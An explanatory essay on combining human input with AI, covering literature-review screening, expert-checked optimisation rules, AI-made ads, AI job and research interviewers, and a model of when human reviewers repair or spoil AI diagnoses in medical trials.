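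That figure is not the AI's error rate, because the reviewers changed their criteria as they read. At first they asked for papers that studied feedback between warming and heat release. The model returned many papers that discussed something similar, and the reviewers realised that they had no clear test for which ones belonged. They eventually required a paper to report a number for the feedback, or enough data to calculate one, a rule the AI could not have applied from the start. Thirteen papers met this requirement.

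Li and colleagues used reviewers' corrections to change their procedure. One reviewer noticed that the model had attributed temperature rises to waste heat when the papers attributed them to urbanisation as a whole. The team wrote criteria for separating the two and added them to the prompt for later runs. Reviewers also found that the model did not distinguish papers that made their own estimates of heat release from papers that copied an estimate from elsewhere, so the team made this distinction a required field for every paper.

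Reviewers can improve more records by correcting the AI's instructions than by correcting records one at a time, because a change to the instructions applies to every paper in the next run. Checking every record also takes longer as the collection grows. But a bad correction to the instructions affects every paper too, so the team kept each version of the prompts and outputs to trace and undo mistakes. The most consequential error to go unnoticed was a person's miscalculation of a summary figure, which nobody spotted for months.

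Screening needed less human input because the rules were clearer. The researchers checked a random sample of 90 records that the model had rejected with high confidence and found none that belonged in the review, so the miss rate in that group is probably below about 4%. They found 12 eligible papers among the records it had rejected with less confidence.

The project had one team, one topic and no comparison condition, so it can't show how much the human input improved the review. Such a comparison would be hard to design because the standard for judging the automated version emerged only as people did the work.

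### Experts correcting the AI's rules

Experts can also check the AI's assumptions before it starts. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested this on choosing software settings and on related optimisation problems. A database or compiler can have many settings, and testing one combination may take hours, so each method could test only 24 combinations. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, suggested four combinations to start from, and a simple optimiser chose most of the others.

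In the human-in-the-loop version, the model first wrote up to ten claims about how the settings affect the results, and an expert reviewed them by email. Nine experts judged 61 claims across eight tasks. They accepted 47, modified 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. The rejected claim was that a database should keep one safeguard against corrupted data on when another is off, which the expert said made no sense as a protection. Each expert needed six to ten exchanges, including follow-up questions about combinations the model had suggested.

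The version with expert-reviewed rules ranked in the best statistical group on 7 of the 8 tasks, compared with 6 for the same model without any rules. But EZR, a simple optimizer that uses no language model and runs in 0.04 seconds, also ranked there on 7. The expert version had a better median result than EZR on seven tasks and tied on the eighth, so it may have a small advantage. Whether that justifies a week or two of emails depends on how much harm a poor setting would do.

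The experiment also doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because Srinivasan and Menzies did not run the same claims without the experts' corrections. The experts had accepted 77% of the claims unchanged. On one task, two experts separately reviewed the same claims, and one ended up with eight rules and the other with six, yet the median results were identical. Both experts may have kept the rules that mattered, or their edits may have made little difference.

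In a larger comparison on 49 datasets, without experts, extra computation helped when the model used it to check its own suggestions. When the model wrote down rules and then suggested settings, it ranked in the best group on 36 datasets, the same as with no rules. When it also checked each suggestion against its rules and revised those that broke them, it ranked in the best group on 44, at a cost of about half a cent per run. The rules were useful, but the model didn't apply them reliably without this check. Adding passages from technical documentation to the prompt gave 33, so more information doesn't always help. But on the eight expert tasks, self-checking reached the best group only 5 times, so the experts may have caught something that it missed.

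### When human input gets in the way

Human input can also restrict the AI without telling it anything useful. *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, summarised in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, compared ads made by human experts, ads made by experts and then edited by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads did best, with click-through rates up to 19% higher than the experts' ads (up to 119 clicks for every 100). Editing the experts' ads with AI brought no significant improvement.

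*The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, found the same difference between creating and modifying ads. Kahn's press account, *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (2025), goes further and describes the edited ads as less effective than the experts' originals. Both descriptions could be right if the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

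The likely explanation is that a finished picture leaves the AI little freedom. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, a model that edits an existing image has to fit its changes to what is already there, and viewers found the edited ads less realistic. A model that starts from nothing can choose a composition and colours that suit each other. A patient's history and a designer's draft both narrow the AI's options, but the history is evidence about the patient, while the draft is only weak evidence about what viewers will click on.

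The study tested only one way of combining designers and AI. Kahn points out that it would have been useful to test having the AI make the ad and a human expert edit it. A designer could also give the AI facts about the customers or the brand without drawing anything, which would be closer to the help that worked in the other experiments.

Other field data support the result for AI working alone. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a study in *Marketing Science* found that, in a live campaign, a carefully designed AI system outperformed both human designers and an AI model optimised only for looks. However, *AI Disguise*, an analysis of more than 16 billion ad views, found that AI-generated images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI.

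In the experiments that NYU Stern describes, telling consumers that AI had made an ad cut the click-through rate by 31.5%. If that drop applied in full to the best AI ads, their 119 clicks would fall to about 82, fewer than the 100 for the expert's ad. A company that has to label its AI images might then do better with the expert's ad.

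## Who should ask the questions: human and AI interviewers

People often hold useful facts without knowing that anyone needs them. A patient who stopped taking a drug last week may not mention it until somebody asks. What people share therefore depends on what they are asked, and an AI can also ask the questions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with job-interview answers, for example, the model wrote the questions and a person supplied the details.

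An interviewer asks a question, judges whether the answer is good enough, then follows up or moves on. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes interview software that divides this work among several language-model agents. The researcher writes the main questions in advance. Before each one, an agent checks whether the respondent has already answered it. If so, another agent can reword the question to account for what they said. A third agent writes follow-up questions, known as probes, until a check finds there have been enough.

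Asking prepared questions is easy to automate, and online forms have done it for decades. Follow-up questions are harder to automate because a good one responds to something odd or missing in the answer, and noticing it may take knowledge of the subject. A firm can also automate the questions without automating the decision based on the answers, such as whether to hire the applicant.

### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

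In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) compared human and AI interviewers at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

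The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and applicants then sat a language and analytical test. In every condition, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the detailed results for applicants who had no choice of interviewer:

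| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, or about ten more per 1,000 applicants (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). They also led to 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own and only 15% expected more offers.

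The AI did better even though 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. These cases count against the AI because the table includes everyone assigned to it.

Recruiters do not appear to have made more offers by becoming more lenient, since more of the people they chose should then have dropped out. Of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 73% started the job, compared with 69% after a human one. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the higher retention came from more people starting the job. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% gain in retention among people who accepted an offer and started work, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

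The July 2026 version keeps the 12% increase in offers and adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The productivity finding is weaker because, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, only some of the hires had performance records, and the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. The review also notes that the experiment took place at one recruitment company and mostly involved entry-level service jobs.

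### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI's interviews were more uniform than the recruiters' but still adapted to each applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a commentary on a January 2026 version, gives a topic-order correlation of 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for the recruiters, so the AI kept more closely to one order. More uniform interviews are easier to compare, which could plausibly help the recruiter who judges them.

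The AI also covered more topics, an average of 6.8 to the recruiters' 5.5. But recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, compared with only about 7% for the AI. Part of the gap in topics therefore reflects a sensible use of time, since a recruiter who learns that an applicant lives too far away has no reason to ask about career goals. By stopping early, recruiters may also have missed a few good hires who would have done well in a full interview.

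Another explanation is that recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, but had not taken part in the AI interviews they judged. They gave the AI interviews higher scores, averaging 2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale, entirely because they gave fewer 1s and more 2s. A recruiter who has just sat through an awkward conversation may score it more harshly than a colleague who reads the transcript. The experiment had no condition in which one recruiter conducted the interview and another judged it, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI's questions from the effect of having someone else judge the interview.

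The recruiters also relied less on AI interviews than on those they conducted themselves. Among applicants who came to a recruitment site, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI one. The language test counted for more after an AI interview, about 14 points compared with 11.5. The recruiters may have trusted the AI less, or they may have learned things in conversation that a recording doesn't convey.

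### The cost of reviewing interviews

The AI interviewed applicants sooner than human interviewers did, but the firm did not hire them sooner. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the median time from application to interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a human interviewer, a difference of about four and a half hours. The median time from interview to offer was longer with the AI, at 6.7 days compared with 2.6. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human interviewer, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

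These figures measure elapsed days, so they don't show how long recruiters spent on each interview. The AI could interview applicants at any hour, but recruiters had to review each interview, so applications probably waited in a queue. The delay matters to this firm because good applicants often apply to several recruiters at once.

The savings also depend on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage market like the Philippines, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The system pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews (10,000 / (2.48 − 1.30)) at the lowest AI price, and never at the highest. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs about $6.37, it pays for itself within 3,000 interviews at any AI price in that range. The estimates leave out the time recruiters need to review an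 interview they didn't conduct, so they probably favour the AI.

After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid position as the recruitment company's chief AI economist. He and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, and the company had no part in the analysis.

### Applicants who could choose

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, because the AI was available immediately. The AI also called applicants who didn't reply to the invitation and explained how it worked before asking them to choose, which may have swayed some of them.

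Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. An employer could therefore use the choice to help judge an applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model by Jabarian and Reshidi in which employers who do this make better hires, while weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment. In their simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results, but no experiment has tested this.

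Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, except that they found the AI less natural. Fewer of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by humans), though only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

### What the experiment leaves open

Recruiters made every hiring decision in *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, so the experiment was not the contest its title suggests. It tested a planned division of labour, which was also associated with better results in the pooled experiments. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can take over asking the questions in routine screening, but it can't show whether recruiters' judgement improves hiring, because every condition included that judgement. To find out, the firm would need to let software decide on some of the same interviews and compare its hires with the recruiters'.

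Jabarian, quoted by Chicago Booth, thinks current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. For these jobs, the firm knew in advance what to ask, and a good interview was largely one that covered those questions.

### More text, but not necessarily better answers

The answers are the product of a research interview, so their quality can be compared directly. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer and analysed 41 typed-chat interviews about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a small open-weight model far weaker than current ones. *AInterviewer* reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

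| Average per interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | 31 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Characters in total | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Seconds to write the next question | 39 | 3 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The AI collected about 65% more text in roughly the same time, mainly because it typed faster. The median interview lasted just under half an hour in both conditions. A human interviewer who speaks doesn't need 39 seconds to ask a question, so the gap would probably be much smaller in a spoken interview. The researchers' limit of 44 questions also affected the number asked, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached it.

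Two coders rated how specific the answers were, from very vague to very detailed, and the ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI interviewers. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favour of the humans to 0.36 in favour of the AI. The standard deviation between interviews was about 0.55 points, so the experiment can't rule out a human advantage of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large. The interval is wide partly because Guven and colleagues corrected it for nine comparisons, but without the correction it would still include a human advantage of roughly half a point.

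Relevance is an even weaker measure of interview quality, because almost every answer in both conditions got the top score for staying on topic.

The AI interviews also had problems that don't show in the averages. Five students used a button to skip a total of 22 questions, and all five were talking to the AI. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its follow-up questions. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and in one interview produced long passages of unrelated text. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews, fixed the system and kept the four human interviews. The results therefore describe the AI after the repair, which is reasonable for judging the method but overstates how well a first attempt would work.

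The amount of text an interview produces is a poor measure of its quality when the goal is to find a particular fact. Suppose that each of an AI's 31 questions has a 2% chance of revealing which drug the patient stopped taking, while each of a physician's 14 questions has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the AI finds the fact with probability 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%, and the physician, with fewer than half the questions, finds it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. To measure them, a researcher would have to know beforehand which facts each respondent holds, and then count how many each interviewer brings out.

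### An AI that suggests questions

AI can also help a human interviewer think of follow-up questions. Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026), in *The Interviewer's Perspective*, built ProbeAssist, which listens to a video interview and displays suggestions beside the video. One version offered keywords when the interviewer asked for them. The other displayed complete questions automatically after each answer. Eighteen people with interviewing experience each held one interview without help and one with each version.

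| Average per interview | No AI | Keywords on request | Automatic full questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 5.83 | 9.83 | 8.72 |
| Of these, suggested by the AI | – | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| Length in minutes | 10.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

With ProbeAssist, the interviewers asked roughly three of the AI's questions and about as many of their own as before. But the interviews were also longer, and at the unassisted pace of 0.58 follow-up questions a minute, the extra time alone would have raised the averages to about 7.9 and 7.3, half of the increase. Whether the longer interviews are good or bad depends on how busy the interviewee is.

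Even the remaining increase is uncertain, because everyone did the unassisted interview first. By the time they used the AI, they had practised and had already met the interviewee. The same research assistant played the interviewee each time, with instructions not to give exhaustive answers by default so that there would be something left to probe. A more talkative expert might have left the AI less to suggest.

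Liu and colleagues studied the interviewers' experience, and their only measure of interview quality was the interviewers' own rating, which rose from 5.6 to about 6 out of 7 with the AI. They did not check whether the additional answers were useful. The interviewers liked having the AI as a backup and said that some suggestions gave them new ideas, but they had to read and judge each one while keeping up a conversation. They did not want the AI to compete with them or assess them.

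A person can also filter the suggestions before the interviewer sees them. In an earlier study, which Liu and colleagues cite for its ethical concerns, a co-interviewer read follow-up questions written by GPT-4o, chose which to pass on and could edit them first. The 17 participating interviewers worried about harmful wording, who would be responsible for it, and the privacy of sensitive answers. They also feared that interviewers would miss gestures or changes of expression while dividing their attention, and that interviewees would feel less respected. A co-interviewer can catch an offensive question, but this takes up a second person's time and the interviewer's attention is still divided. The study did not measure whether the relayed questions brought out better answers.

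### Interviews with experts

In an interview with an expert, unlike in routine screening, the interviewer often doesn't know in advance which facts matter. If an engineer mentions in passing that a test "usually" succeeds, a good interviewer will ask about the times it fails. Keeping to the interview guide may have helped the AI in recruitment, but it is of little use here. Knowledge of the field matters more, and current models may well have more of it than a research assistant with a prepared list of questions. The experiments so far mostly used older or smaller models, so this remains unsettled.

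Some of the closest evidence comes from software engineering. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), a customised version of ChatGPT interviewed software professionals and students by voice for 10 to 15 minutes. Half the interviews covered refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and half covered using AI to plan and manage software projects. Of the 66 people whose submissions the researchers analysed, 19 had at least ten years of experience.

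About 91% of them rated the interview positively, and 95% found the questions clear. But 29% complained that the questions were generic, 29% said the AI took too little account of their answers (these two groups overlapped), and 27% said it did not go deep enough. When asked to compare the AI with a human interviewer, 38% leaned towards the human, 20% towards the AI, and the rest chose the midpoint.

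These ratings come only from people who finished and submitted their interviews, so anyone who gave up in frustration is missing. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison. The researchers received AI-written summaries instead of full transcripts, so they could not check what the AI had failed to ask or had left out. A shallow interview can still run smoothly and produce a tidy summary, which makes it hard to detect, especially for a researcher who wasn't there.

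*MimiTalk* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which ten researchers from different fields conducted both human and AI interviews, and the transcripts were then analysed blind for themes. The AI interviews brought out technical insights and candid views on sensitive topics, while the human ones were better at capturing cultural and emotional nuances. This suggests that an AI interviewer might be better at drawing out an engineer's technical knowledge than the reasons colleagues ignore a safety rule. Because only ten researchers took part, this is a hypothesis worth testing on people whose knowledge the interviewer can check afterwards.

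## Reviewing the AI's finished answer

Once an AI has the information it needs and has produced an answer, a human reviewer may correct a mistake but may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. An accurate AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. Organisations often overlook this risk and treat review as a safety check that can only help.

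### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The repair rate, r, is the probability that the reviewer corrects an answer that was wrong, and the spoil rate, s, is the probability that the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A share 1 − s of the right answers survives the review, and a share r of the wrong ones becomes right, so:

accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

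Subtracting the AI's accuracy, a, gives the change in accuracy from review, (1 − a)r − as. Review raises accuracy only if a is below r / (r + s).

A reviewer who repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones has these effects on 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
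| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The reviewer breaks even when the AI is right about 89% of the time (0.40 / 0.45). The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows and becomes harmful only because a more accurate AI leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. When the AI is 98% accurate, review improves the result only if the repair rate is more than 49 times the spoil rate. To meet that condition, a reviewer who repaired every error could spoil at most 2% of the right answers, and one who repaired 40% of errors could spoil fewer than one in 120.

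Reviewers change as the AI improves. A better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to see, which lowers r, and people may less often overrule an AI they trust, which lowers both rates. The formula can't predict how these changes balance out, so r and s have to be measured with the AI that people will use.

Some reviewers substitute their own answer every time. If such a reviewer is right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, then r = h and s = 1 − h. The break-even point is therefore h, so they help only if they are more accurate than the AI. Improving on a more accurate AI requires leaving most of its answers alone and overruling it only for a good reason.

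### When review is worthwhile even with a very accurate AI

Like average accuracy, the formula counts all errors equally, so it can miss the benefit of preventing rare, serious ones. With the 98% accurate AI, the reviewer repairs 8 answers and spoils 49, so review is worthwhile only if the repaired errors are on average about six times as harmful as the ones the reviewer introduces. That is quite possible if the AI occasionally misses meningitis and the reviewer's mistakes mostly lead to an unnecessary scan. But the reviewer would have to catch the dangerous errors in particular, and an average repair rate doesn't measure that.

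An AI with high overall accuracy can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar cases. If an AI is right 98% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on a rare disease, the same reviewer would raise accuracy on that disease to 73%. Sending only those cases to the reviewer would therefore help, even though reviewing every case would lower overall accuracy.

The reviewer may also know a relevant fact that the AI doesn't, and have little reason to change answers that this fact doesn't affect. The repair rate can then be high and the spoil rate close to zero. If the spoil rate is exactly zero, review can't lower accuracy, however good the AI is.

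### What published results can reveal about r and s

Studies usually report the AI's accuracy without a reviewer, a, and the accuracy after review, p. These two figures don't determine both r, the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and s, the share of right answers the reviewer makes wrong, but they do give a minimum for one of them. If p is higher than a, r is at least (p − a) / (1 − a), its value if the reviewer spoiled no right answers. If p is lower than a, s is at least (a − p) / a, its value if the reviewer corrected no wrong ones. Measuring both rates requires following individual answers through the review, which few medical trials do.

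### Four trials of AI-assisted diagnosis

Medicine has the best evidence on this question, because several randomised trials also measured the AI alone. The most cited is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), though it is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders, who didn't know which group each physician was in, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

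*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians pasted the whole case into the model. Some saw its assessment before giving their own, while others wrote their answers first and then received a comparison of their answers with the model's.

Two trials from overlapping research teams in Germany tested diagnosis in rheumatology, each using three written cases. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 medical students for *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. The ALLIANCE trial, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026), recruited 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified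 for medical use in the European Union.

| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Points on a rubric | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Points on a rubric | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Points on a rubric | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Roemer and colleagues | Correct top diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
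| ALLIANCE | Correct top diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

### Why GPT-4 did better without the physicians

The gap between 76% and 92% in the first trial became a well-known argument against keeping physicians in the loop. It can't be used to calculate a spoil rate, which would be at least 17% with 92% as a and 76% as p, because a rubric score isn't the share of answers that are right and the physicians never saw the answers that scored 92%. Those answers came from a prompt that the researchers had developed over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own prompts and some had never used a chatbot. The gap therefore includes good answers that the physicians never got as well as ones they rejected.

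The 92% also comes from only three runs on six cases, and its advantage over unaided physicians has a wide interval, from 2 to 30 points. Physicians with GPT-4 had an adjusted gain of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* points out that this second interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial didn't show that GPT-4 was useless to them. The review also notes that nobody tested the popular explanations for the small gain, such as physicians sticking to their first impression.

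Everett and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gap was due to how the physicians used the model. When the AI received the full case and a prompt designed for the job, physicians came close to its score. Different participants, graders and versions of GPT-4 may explain some of the change. The AI's score is also uncertain, because it is based on 30 responses and is given as 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results section. Neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI alone, but with so few responses this is weak evidence that the physicians and the AI were equally good.

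For the physicians who answered first, Everett and colleagues compared the score for the final diagnosis and next steps before and after the AI's comments. The score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. An AI reviewer can therefore also make answers worse, though here it helped about four times as often as it did harm. These figures can't be used to calculate r and s for a physician reviewing an AI, because the AI was in effect reviewing the physician.

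### Two rheumatology trials with opposite results

The students in Roemer and colleagues' study got 77.5% of cases right with the AI, compared with 71.6% for the AI alone, even though students without the AI got only a third right. They must have corrected at least 21% of the AI's errors, (77.5 − 71.6) / (100 − 71.6), assuming they made none of its right answers wrong. If they made 5% of its right answers wrong, they corrected 33% of its errors. Both figures treat the students as reviewers of the same answers that the AI gave alone. They may have got better answers by asking it further questions, or checked its suggestions against other references, which they were also allowed to use. Students with the AI spent an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 seconds for those without it.

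In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians using the software were faster but no more accurate than those using their usual resources. They took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians in both groups first gave a diagnosis without help, and about 22% to 23% of these were right. The software and ordinary searching each then raised accuracy by about 11 points.

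Physicians with the software got the same score as the software alone. With a and p both equal to one third, the formula requires s to be twice r. The physicians might have accepted every answer, making both rates zero, or they might have repaired 20% of the wrong answers and spoiled 40% of the right ones. The trial's exploratory analyses suggest the first, since they found substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance. If the physicians rarely rejected a right answer, they can't have repaired many wrong ones either.

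Saving more than half the time would be valuable to a busy clinic if accuracy stayed the same, but the trial was too small to show that it did. A rough interval for the difference in accuracy, treating every answer as independent, runs from 14 percentage points worse with the software to 10 points better. With only three cases, the results also depend heavily on which diseases the researchers picked. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with the software, while only a third of their top diagnoses were right, so many physicians would probably not have asked a colleague for help.

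In both trials, people using the AI scored close to what the AI scored alone. So did the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study who saw the AI's assessment first. For someone choosing between such systems, the accuracy of the AI alone may be a better guide to the final result than the reviewers' skill, at least on written cases where the AI and the reviewers have the same facts.

### Members of the public as reviewers

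People with no medical training can lose a large share of an AI's right answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked them to play the patient, name the conditions they were considering and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all old models now. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

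When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group.

The transcripts show two separate losses. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. This loss comes from the information the AI received, so reviewing its answer carefully would not have prevented it.

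The second loss happened when people chose what to put in their final answer. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, so if at most 34.5% of its users named one, they dropped at least 47% of its correct suggestions. For Command R+, the figure is at least 53%. The true spoil rates are higher if some users thought of a relevant condition without the model's help.

Such high rates can arise without people distrusting the models. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users had to choose among them. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Users would have had less to get wrong if the AI had given one clear answer. A physician would presumably choose much better from the same list, so these rates are weak evidence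 about expert reviewers.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The more accurate an AI is, the less a reviewer can improve its answers. In October 2026, Microsoft published a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and provides only the information they request.

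EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases in a benchmark. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. In a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

The system's lead over physicians depends heavily on the resources they are allowed. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the 21 physicians in the 2025 comparison were all generalists working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They scored 19.9%. The system was nearly four times as accurate as they were, but 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could use references in the newer comparison. Even that comparison didn't include specialists, who would normally handle such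 cases, often in teams. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's improvement came from the models it runs on, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably raise its score further.

These comparisons measure AI alone and humans alone, so they can't give r or s, but they do show how good a reviewer would have to be. When the system is 83% accurate, the repair rate must be at least 4.9 times the spoil rate for review not to lower accuracy. If the system's errors were no harder for generalists than other cases, a generalist might repair 36% of them, which is their accuracy working alone. That generalist could then spoil at most 7% of the system's right answers. But in at least 47% of all cases (83% minus 36%), the system was right and physicians working alone were wrong. A reviewing physician would have to give up their own diagnosis in at least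 about 87% of those cases, while still keeping it often enough to correct the system's mistakes.

Review can help more where the AI is less likely to be right. Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, from April 2026, which tested a preview of OpenAI's older o1 model on real emergency patients. At triage, when little is known about a patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two experienced physicians. For review to improve on o1's accuracy, the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects would need to be only about twice the share of right answers the reviewer spoils.

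Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If some of those physicians then reviewed the system's assessments, researchers could directly count how many wrong diagnoses the physicians corrected and how many correct ones they changed to wrong ones.

### Diagnosis and choice of treatment

A reviewer who doesn't improve an AI's diagnosis may still improve its treatment plan. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons describes diagnosis as sorting a patient into a category and management as setting priorities. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to avoid surgery. Even if an AI identifies the cancer correctly, it can't match the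 treatment to the patient's priorities unless somebody provides them.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five treatment cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review article, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 appeared to help more than in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, but according to the review, differences in the tasks, the scoring or the available information could explain the contrast. The gain reflects how much GPT-4 helped physicians, so it doesn't show that physicians improve the AI's own treatment plans.

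In the April 2026 study, o1 scored 89% on the next steps for five written cases, while physicians scored 34%. Such results don't support the claim in Parsons's headline that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. But a written case gives the AI every fact that the graders will use, so a physician's knowledge of an actual patient can't affect the score. In a clinic, that knowledge could give a reviewer a high repair rate.

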